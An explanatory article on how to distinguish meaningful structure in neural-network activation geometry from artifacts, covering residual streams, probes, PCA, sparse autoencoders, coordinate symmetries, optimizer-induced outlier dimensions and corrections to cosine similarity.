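# How to tell meaningful geometry in a neural network's activations from artifacts

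## What a claim about activation geometry says

Activation geometry is the study of how the internal states of a neural network lie relative to one another. A network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, measure which points lie close together, in which direction they differ and what shape they form. They treat these measurements as evidence about how the network represents months, ages, places or the truth of a statement. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models.

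### One sentence through a transformer

A language model that has to continue the text "The season after spring is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table learned during training. Every vector in the network's main pathway has the same number of entries. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), that number is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta.

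The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "spring". A feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts leave the incoming vector in place and add a new one to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes for layer ℓ as

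h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers added at that position. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights and "writes" to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication.

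An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. All activations of a layer lie in that layer's activation space, which has one axis per coordinate. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the five-token sentence yields 160 activations, and a finding about a word's activation needs to specify the layer and token position. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for circles of months and similar concepts in this model. At the token that names the month, they could recover the circles at every depth they probed. At the last token of the prompt, they could recover them only from somewhere between layers 22 and 25 onward.

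A normalization step rescales the stream's vector before each part of a layer receives it. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies the results by learned weights. Doubling an activation therefore doesn't change what the next part receives. Length still matters indirectly, because the same addition from a layer changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector again and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix whose rows are the tokens' unembedding vectors. The score for "summer" is the inner product (defined below) of the normalized activation at "is" with the unembedding vector of "summer". The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities.

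Some recent models widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this design, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four streams. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that a typical attention or MLP site in that model effectively uses about two of them, and that the streams point in different directions. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to these models.

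### The tools, on four small vectors

Suppose a toy network has only three coordinates, and that four season words produce these activations at some layer:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| spring | (3, 0, 1) |
| summer | (0, 2, 1) |
| autumn | (−3, 0, 1) |
| winter | (0, −2, 1) |

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For spring and summer it is 3·0 + 0·2 + 1·1 = 1. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, about 3.16 for spring and 2.24 for summer. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths, which gives 0.14 for spring and summer and −0.8 for spring and autumn. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference, about 3.6 for spring and summer and 6 for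 spring and autumn.

A direction is a vector of length one that someone proposes as representing a concept. Here (0, 1, 0) seems to represent warmth, because its inner product is 2 with summer, −2 with winter and 0 with the other two. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations of inputs that have the property, subtract the average of those that lack it, and rescale the result to length one. Summer minus winter is (0, 4, 0), which rescales to (0, 1, 0).

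Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the mean, here (0, 0, 1), finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The variances of the four seasons along the three axes are 4.5, 2 and 0, so the first component accounts for 69% of the variance and the second for the rest. A plot of these two components keeps all the variance and shows the seasons in calendar order around a loop. When activations have 4,096 coordinates, a two-component plot may leave out most of the variance.

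A linear probe is a weight vector w and a constant b, fitted so that the inner product of w with the activation, plus b, predicts a label. The weights (0, 1, 0) with b = 0 predict warmth perfectly. The weights (0, 1, 5) with b = −5 also do, because the third entry of the activation is 1 for every season, so the added 5 and −5 cancel. The two probes give the same output on all the data, but the cosine similarity of their weights is 0.2.

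The difference shows up in steering, which means changing an activation during a run of the network to see how the output changes. Adding (0, 1, 0) to spring gives (3, 1, 1), a step toward summer's side of the plot. Adding (0, 1, 5) gives (3, 1, 6), far from anything a season word produces. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace much confusion to the fact that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though they are lists of the same length. For example, doubling the second entry of every activation also doubles the step from winter to summer, but the probe's second weight must be halved to give the same reading.

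Steering from spring to autumn can follow different paths. A straight line passes through (0, 0, 1), where no season lies, while a path around the loop passes through summer. The loop is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface of lower dimension than the space around it, and consists of the points (3 cos θ, 2 sin θ, 1) for every angle θ. Researchers call a point on-manifold if it falls in the region that ordinary inputs produce and off-manifold if it falls outside. But the data here are only four points, and the curve between them is an interpolation. It is a further assumption that a point halfway from spring to summer stands for anything, such as late spring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that this kind of assumption fails for a well-known ring of weekdays.

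A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE training as minimizing the squared error of the rewritten activation plus a penalty on the number of dictionary directions in use. The coefficients cannot be negative, so a direction and its opposite need separate dictionary entries. Starting from the constant (0, 0, 1), an SAE can rewrite the seasons with four directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and their opposites, using one per season. PCA describes the same four points with two axes. Both descriptions are exact, so the number of "features" depends partly on the method.

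### Directions, and then circles

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that activations are sparse sums of directions, each standing for one concept. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write it as

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ,

where the c's are concept directions, the a's are positive amounts and k is small next to the number of concepts available. In their example, the activation for "Paris" might combine France, capital cities and art, and would be unlikely to include baseball. A language model presumably has far more concepts than coordinates, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, only nearly so.

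In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit the popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. They counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. A single counterexample can refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept the network uses has a direction, but almost nothing can refute the weak version, that some do. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one data set, and a case they cite shows why. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The researchers had first tested for the wrong concept, black against white pieces, and those probes were right 62–75% of the time. Probes on the same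 network for the mover's own pieces against the opponent's reached 99%.

Engels and colleagues supplied the best-known counterexamples to the strong version. They grouped the dictionary directions of SAEs by cosine similarity and found that some groups formed circles, including ones for the months of the year in the openly available language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count a feature as genuinely multi-dimensional only if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog.

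The four toy seasons do not meet that definition. Spring and autumn lie on one axis, summer and winter on the other, and no season has a nonzero value on both, so two lines describe the data as well as a loop does. Twelve months spaced around the same loop would not split between two lines this way. A circle is still "linear" in one sense, since it lies in a flat plane within activation space, and a weaker version of the hypothesis includes it. In that version, Mackey and colleagues add a sum of points on curved or multi-dimensional pieces to the sum of directions.

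### Five kinds of claim

Published findings make claims of different kinds, and each kind can go wrong in its own way.

A claim about distance is a claim that points with similar meanings lie near each other. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short puzzles about people's ages. They fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.999. Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated with the output distances at only 0.36, so which points count as near depends on whether distance is measured along the curve or in a straight line.

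Refusal is the standard example of a direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted one average activation from another to get a single vector, and could change whether a model refuses a request by adding that vector to the activations or by removing its direction from them. Yao and colleagues accept both results but object that only the effect of adding the vector depends on its length, so together the results support less than the phrase "a single direction" suggests.

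Claims about angles usually concern right angles. Kiho Park and colleagues (2024) reported that concepts that can vary independently, such as a noun's gender and its language, have perpendicular directions when measured with a specially chosen inner product. Lee and colleagues note the objection that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The claims about the months and the years of history both describe a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the years lie in order along a rippled line.

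A claim about dimension is a claim about how many independent directions a representation occupies. Mackey and colleagues trained a network with a 16-dimensional residual stream to add numbers modulo 53, alongside a second task. They found that four dimensions contained 99.5% of the variance due to the addition, which fits the two circles they had identified by other means.

### Artifact, inherited, used

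Suppose one of these claims is correct as a description: the plot does show a loop. Three verdicts remain open.

The loop may be an artifact, a pattern produced by the method, the dimension or the sample size that appears even without the claimed structure. It may be inherited, meaning that it is present in the activations but the statistics of the text are enough to explain it. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in simple word vectors trained only on which words occur near each other. Or the loop may be used, meaning that the network's later layers rely on it when they process ordinary inputs. A loop can be both inherited and used, since a network can pick up a pattern from text and then compute with it. A network can also pick up a pattern and not compute with it. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, which holds months on a circle, answers "what month is six months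 after August?" by adding 6 and 8 in base-10 arithmetic and then converting 14 to February.

The same picture can fit all three. For example, a researcher might extract a real model's activations for the four season words, each with 4,096 coordinates, apply PCA, and get the toy plot of four points in calendar order around a loop.

In the first case the four activations are random. PCA still produces a flat picture of four points, and four points can follow one another around their center in only three different orders, if the starting point and the sense of rotation do not matter. One of the three is the calendar, so a third of all random scatters would pass. (With twelve months the chance falls to about one in 20 million, which is why the number of points matters so much.)

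In the second case, the training text mentions each season most often alongside its neighbors, and the model's word vectors reflect those counts. The loop is real and would appear in any other random sample of text. But the later layers use other coordinates to distinguish the four words and have memorized which season follows which. If the researcher erases the two plotted coordinates and leaves the other 4,094 alone, the model still continues "The season after spring is" with "summer".

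In the third case, the later layers advance the position on the loop by a quarter turn. Erasing the two coordinates now ruins the answer, and moving them from spring's position to summer's changes the answer to "autumn". The plot looks the same in all three cases.

Separating them takes the nine checks below. The first five need little more than the activations, the next two need other networks, the eighth needs the training text or statistics from it, and the last needs the running model.

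1. Does the finding depend on the choice of coordinates? Dividing the first entry of every season by 3 and the second by 2 turns the ellipse into a circle.
2. Do a few large dimensions, or sheer scale, drive the similarity scores? If the third entry of each season were 10 instead of 1, the cosine similarity of spring and summer would rise from 0.14 to 0.94, with every distance unchanged.
3. Do perpendicular directions mean anything, given how common they are in high dimension and how easily whitening, a change of coordinates that removes correlations, produces them?
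4. Could the plotting method have made the shape? This applies to PCA and also to t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that draw high-dimensional data in a plane by keeping neighbors together.
5. Can the data support the stated dimension, curvature or hole? Four points never span more than three dimensions, whatever the concept needs.
6. Does the pattern also appear in random data, or in the same network before training?
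7. If the claim is that two networks share a geometry, does the similarity score exceed what unrelated networks would get?
8. Do the statistics of the text explain the shape without the network?
9. Does the output change in the predicted way when someone intervenes on the pattern, and does the network rely on it for ordinary inputs?

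## Check whether the finding depends on the choice of coordinates

Suppose we replace every vector h in a trained transformer's residual stream with Rh, where R is an invertible matrix. To compensate, we replace each matrix M that reads from the stream with MR⁻¹ and each matrix W that writes to it with RW. A layer reading from the stream then computes MR⁻¹Rh = Mh, as before. Ignoring normalization, the network gives the same output on every input, although the numbers in the stream have changed. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) give this as the reason not to expect individual coordinates of the stream to be special. A finding that holds for h but not for Rh depends on the choice of coordinates, which the network's function does not determine.

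### Which changes a network permits

Normalization restricts R. RMSNorm divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, which a rotation (here including reflections) preserves. Rotating before RMSNorm therefore gives the same result as rotating after it, which isn't true of stretching an axis. *ARO* (2026) describes the resulting exact symmetry, in which a single rotation shared by the token embeddings, every layer and the unembedding leaves the function unchanged. These parts must share the rotation because they all add to, or read from, the same running total.

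RMSNorm's learned weights, one per coordinate, don't prevent an engineer from rotating the coordinates of a finished network, because the engineer can first fold them into the matrix that follows. During training, the weights stay separate and tied to the original axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists them, along with an unembedding held fixed during training, among the things that prevent a network from absorbing a rotation.

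Inside an attention head there is more freedom. The head decides how strongly one position attends to another by taking the inner product of a query, W_Q x, and a key, W_K y. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by the transpose of its inverse leaves that inner product unchanged. (Some models normalize queries and keys or rotate them by position, which leaves fewer choices.)

The hidden neurons of an MLP allow the fewest changes of coordinates. They apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. So we can't rotate these neurons freely without changing what the network computes. We can still reorder them or, with ReLU, multiply a neuron's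 incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

Here is what each change preserves:

| Change | Where a network permits it | What survives | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons | Hidden layer of a ReLU MLP | Which inputs switch each neuron on | Distances, angles |
| Rotation | Residual stream | Distances, angles, circles, PCA variances | Which coordinates are large, how many are zero |
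| Invertible linear map | Queries and keys of a plain attention head; linear networks | Straight lines, planes, number of dimensions, whatever a linear probe can read | Distances, angles, the order of PCA components, the difference between a circle and an ellipse |
| Smooth invertible map | No single matrix can undo it | Connected pieces, holes, the dimension of a manifold | Straightness, curvature, linear readability |

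The map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is smooth and invertible. It bends the horizontal axis into a parabola, and a linear probe can no longer read off the original y, but a closed loop stays a closed loop. This kind of change matters mainly when we compare different layers or networks, which may hold the same information in differently curved forms.

### An angle that depends on the units

The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 3, these vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their inner product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity is now 8/10 = 0.8.

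A linear layer that reads these vectors can cancel the stretch by dividing its first column of weights by 3. For example, if it added the two coordinates with weights (1, 1) before the stretch, it got 2 for one vector and 0 for the other, and it gets the same results after the stretch with weights (1/3, 1). Stretching the axis by a factor s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1). Shrinking it to a third gives −0.8, and some choice of s gives any value strictly between −1 and 1. Three researchers could therefore call the same two concepts independent, similar and opposed while describing the same function.

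The ordinary inner product has some standing in a trained transformer. The model has particular weights, and RMSNorm rules out stretching some coordinates of the residual stream and compensating in the weights, because the overall length of an activation enters the computation. But a layer that reads the stream through a matrix M responds only to Mh, where h is the activation. For that layer, the distance between two activations h and h′ is the length of M(h − h′), and a layer with a different matrix has a different distance. The plain distance weights all coordinates equally and need not match the distance any layer uses.

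A paper that makes a claim about angles or distances should specify the inner product and justify choosing it, as the work on perpendicular concepts does. Claims that a probe can decode a property, or that months lie in a plane in calendar order, don't depend on the inner product. A linear change of coordinates may stretch the circle of months into an ellipse, but December still lies between November and January.

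### When single axes are special

Activations have a privileged basis when their coordinate axes behave differently from perpendicular axes drawn at random. An MLP's hidden layer has one because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Theory predicts that the residual stream has none, so a feature there should spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its magnitude in each.

Measurements contradicted this. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6.

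To detect a privileged basis without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do sums of such directions. Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis of an activation should therefore be about 3. A vector with 1,000 entries of which only one is nonzero has a kurtosis of almost 1,000. The real activations were far above 3, and after a random rotation the same activations came out almost exactly at 3. (The test works in one direction only: a value of 3 does not prove that the axes are ordinary.)

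The researchers then tested two possible causes of the heavy tails. The first was normalization, since LayerNorm, the older relative of RMSNorm, treats coordinates individually. Replacing it with a version that has a single learned scale left the tails at least as heavy as before. The second was rounding error, but rotating every matrix of a finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against that explanation.

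The most informative experiment trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. In one model, all layers shared one rotation, so they computed in common axes that differed from the stream's. The heavy tails appeared in the layers' axes and not in the stream's. In another model, each layer had its own rotation, and only slight tails remained. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so transformers do not need special axes. The group suspected that the tails came from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, but did not test a different one.

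### How Adam singles out coordinates

The direction of a step taken by Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, depends on the choice of coordinates. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the result is nearly the sign of each gradient entry. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's step points along (1, 1), about 27° away from the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (√10, 0) and Adam's step points exactly along it. Plain gradient descent moves in the same direction in both cases.

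Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

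In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with several optimizers, including their own OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in randomly rotated axes. They concluded that Adam is the primary cause of the unusually large activations found in a few coordinates, but other factors can also produce them.

| Optimizer | Learned scales in normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
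|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others. All the models in the table used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. With the ordinary softmax, even OrthoAdam with a single scale gave a kurtosis of 323. Removing the outliers therefore took two architectural changes, the single scale and the modified softmax, as well as OrthoAdam. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the combination also reduced kurtosis at tokens after the first from 351.9 to 3.0.

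Later work supports this. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined a single-scale RMSNorm with Muon, an optimizer that rescales a whole matrix of gradients at once, and added a learned projection after the embeddings. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens developed no extreme outliers.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorted optimizers by whether rotating the starting weights merely rotates the trained weights. This holds for gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo, but not for Adam, RMSProp, Lion or Adafactor. Singh tested this by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair differed only by a rotation of queries and keys inside each head, so they initially computed the same function. They also saw the same data in the same order.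 With SGD, the two models matched throughout training up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than a control pair that differed by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, their combined query-key matrices differed by 56%.

Adam also affects properties that rotation cannot change. In the same experiments, Singh measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the change, of what training added to the query-key matrices. It averaged 17.1 with Adam and 12.3 with SGD. Two networks trained on the same task may therefore differ in dimension because of their optimizers.

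Changing the optimizer late in training seems to matter less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam in fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and effectively tied on the other two. Perhaps earlier training had already fixed the axes, and an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes wouldn't tend to move them.

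There is also evidence that the original axes help Adam learn. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when their weights are randomly rotated, and that rotating all the weights together does more harm than rotating each layer's weights separately. This is compatible with the finding that transformers train normally with a rotated residual stream, because that experiment mixed only the stream's coordinates, not all the weights of a layer.

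### How much a single coordinate tells us

A coordinate can have unusually large values without representing anything. Kaul and colleagues found these outliers in the same coordinates regardless of the input, and suspected that they are by-products of the optimizer.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the content of individual coordinates more directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each coordinate of one language model to the best-correlated coordinate of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. They then rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the matching. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference to the correlations.

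Rotating the axes made a small difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They were also slightly better at matching a set of linguistic features and people's brain responses to sentences. But they did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find.

Two networks' activations can even be identical except for the choice of axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that in idealized residual networks, a typical dense change of basis gives a second network whose activations are an exact linear function of the first's, although no coordinate in one is a multiple of a coordinate in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that real transformers come close to this. It compares models with the same architecture but different random starts, up to the 70-million-parameter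 Pythia-70m, and concludes that their activations agree up to a rotation of the residual stream. The 0.02 gap de Varda and colleagues measured suggests that the rotation between two models isn't entirely random.

A sensible way to test a claim such as "coordinate 1,512 responds to plural nouns" is to compare that coordinate with the coordinates of a randomly rotated copy of the same activations. If the best rotated coordinate responds to plural nouns just as well, the result is no evidence that coordinate 1,512 is special.

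### The same function with a different geometry

The changes so far rewrite the same activations in the same number of coordinates. A network with more neurons than it needs can also change in other ways, and these can alter its geometry far more.

A linear network with one hidden unit can compute the same function with different hidden activations. If it multiplies its input first by a and then by b, it computes 4x whenever ab = 4, so for the input 1 the hidden activation, a, can be any nonzero number. If a² + b² must also be as small as possible, only a = b = 2 and a = b = −2 remain, so the square of the activation must be 4 but its sign can still vary.

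Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the solutions for linear networks with two layers of weights and any number of units. They described the geometry by the similarity matrix HᵀH, where each column of H holds the hidden activations for one input, so each entry of the matrix is the inner product of the activations for two inputs. Multiplying the first layer's weights by an invertible Q and the second layer's by Q⁻¹ preserves the output but changes the similarity matrix to HᵀQᵀQH. In general, the matrix stays the same only if Q is a rotation. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose a solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers.

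Requiring small weights removes this freedom, as in the one-unit example. The training data completely determine the similarity matrix among solutions that minimize the sum of all squared weights. They also determine it among solutions that minimize the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights, but the matrix is generally different, so the geometry is unique only relative to the chosen criterion. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights singles out such solutions, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

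*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. In the paper, a feature is one neuron's activity across all the inputs. Previous work had cataloged many ways to change such a network's weights without changing its function. The paper proves that the effects of all these changes on the activations reduce to adding, duplicating or scaling features, and to the reverse operations. For example, neurons can be added without changing the function if their outgoing weights are zero or if two of them cancel each other.

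Their running example is XOR, the task of deciding whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons, of which 296 converged, and found six main types of solution in two families. One family depends only on u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and the other only on v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A member of each is

- network A: 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2
- network B: ReLU(v + √2) − 2·ReLU(v) − 1/√2

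Both give 1/√2 when the signs differ and −1/√2 when they match. They disagree elsewhere, for instance at (0, 0), so they are different functions that solve the same task. Now give network A a third neuron, 3·ReLU(v + √2), with an outgoing weight of zero. The new network computes exactly the same function as A on every possible input. The inner products of the hidden activations are:

| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B | A with the silent neuron |
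|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The columns for A and B have a correlation of −0.03. Adding the silent neuron to A leaves its function unchanged, but the new column has a correlation of only 0.08 with A's original column and 0.99 with the column for B, which computes a different function. Anyone who inferred the new network's function from its similarity matrix would wrongly conclude that it computes the same function as B.

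Theiss and colleagues separate the two contributions by writing the similarity matrix as

HᵀH = Σ γᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σ δₖ uₖuₖᵀ.

The f's are essential features, which the function needs in some form, and the u's are auxiliary features, whose effects on the output are zero or cancel. In ReLU networks, scaling can give the coefficients γ and δ any positive values, so even the essential part has no fixed shape. Wider networks can have more auxiliary features. For 100 inputs in general position with at least 99 coordinates each, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum can bring the correlation with any chosen similarity matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever function the network computes.

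Minimizing the sum of the squared weights and biases helps here too. It removes the silent neuron, whose incoming weights and bias add 27 to the sum but which contributes nothing to the output. It also removes every auxiliary feature and gives each essential feature a coefficient that matches the size of its contribution to the function. If the essential features also satisfy a linear independence condition, all minimum-norm versions of the network have the same similarity matrix, regardless of width. All six XOR solutions satisfy this condition. The minimum-norm version of network A has the inner products in the first column of the table, each divided by √3.

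### From small networks to transformers

These theorems cover only fully connected networks with a single hidden layer. In the linear case, they identify every way to preserve the network's function. Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have done the same for nonlinear functions, and they leave out changes that involve several layers at once. Neither paper covers attention or residual streams.

An MLP inside a transformer has one hidden layer, so adding a silent neuron or duplicating an existing one can change the geometry of its hidden neurons while leaving what it adds to the residual stream exactly the same. Researchers find rings of months and refusal directions in the stream, so these would not change. The stream's own geometry could change in a similar way if layers wrote to directions that no later layer reads. Normalization would limit this, because any added length shrinks the rest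 of the activation.

Theiss and colleagues argue that geometry and function need not go together when a network has surplus neurons, even if its task is difficult. Harder tasks might leave fewer solutions, but they point out that models have tended to grow along with their tasks.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine which solution training selects. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favors small norms, but neither paper shows that a trained transformer reaches the minimum. The closest evidence comes from a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that Braun and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits. After training from small initial weights, the network's similarity matrix followed the digit classes. They later rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

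## Correct similarity scores for dominant dimensions and scale

The oversized coordinates that Adam tends to produce can make two unrelated tokens look alike. Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates. The first equals 30 for every token, and the other 767 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Apart from the first coordinate, no two tokens have anything in common. That coordinate adds 30 · 30 = 900 to the inner product of any two activations, and the others add 0 on average. The squared length of an activation is about 900 + 767 = 1,667, so the expected cosine similarity is about

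900 / 1,667 ≈ 0.54.

Centering, or subtracting the average activation, sets the first coordinate to 0 for every token. The cosine similarity between two random tokens then falls to 0, give or take about 0.04, while the distance between them stays at about 39.

Now suppose the first coordinate is 30 for half of the tokens and −30 for the other half. The cosine is about 0.54 for two tokens with the same sign and −0.54 for two with opposite signs, so it mostly measures whether the signs match. The average cosine over random pairs is 0, so it doesn't reveal the problem, and centering doesn't help because the mean activation is already 0. A coordinate can therefore dominate cosine similarity through its mean or its variance, and the two cases need different corrections.

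### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts. This average would be 0 if activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Two other language models, BERT and ELMo, were also anisotropic in every layer above the input. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone, and proposed subtracting the random-pair average from every similarity score. Without this correction, an average cosine of 0.95 between occurrences of the same word would suggest that context hardly matters, even if random words averaged 0.99 and were therefore more alike than the occurrences.

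Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce these high averages. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and divided by the average cosine, which gives each coordinate's share. They also deleted the coordinate with the largest share, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs and checked how much of the variance in the original scores the new ones explained. These are the results for one late layer of each model:

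| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share of the top coordinate | Share of the top three | Variance explained without the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% |

In GPT-2, removing three or five coordinates instead of one lowered the last figure to 23%. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. No coordinate had a share above 11% in the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector regardless of context.

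This undermined a 2019 finding that occurrences of the same word in the late layers of GPT-2 seemed no more alike than random words, as if context had replaced the word's identity. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer of all four models, and the average cosine of random tokens never exceeded 0.25. Subtracting the random-pair average could not have revealed this, because it lowers all scores in a layer by the same amount and so doesn't change which pairs look most similar.

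### What each correction keeps and destroys

The last two columns of this table show the result of each correction on the two invented examples. The first coordinate is always 30 in one example and switches between 30 and −30 in the other.

| Correction | Keeps | Destroys | Cosine, constant | Cosine, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Nothing | 0.54 | ±0.54 |
| Centering | Differences and distances between activations | Position relative to the origin | 0 | ±0.54 |
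| Standardizing: centering, then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | Whatever a linear probe can read | Distances, relative sizes of coordinates | 0 (a constant coordinate has to be dropped) | ±0.001 |
| Centering, then removing the top principal components | Distances within the remaining directions | Everything along the removed directions | 0 | 0 |
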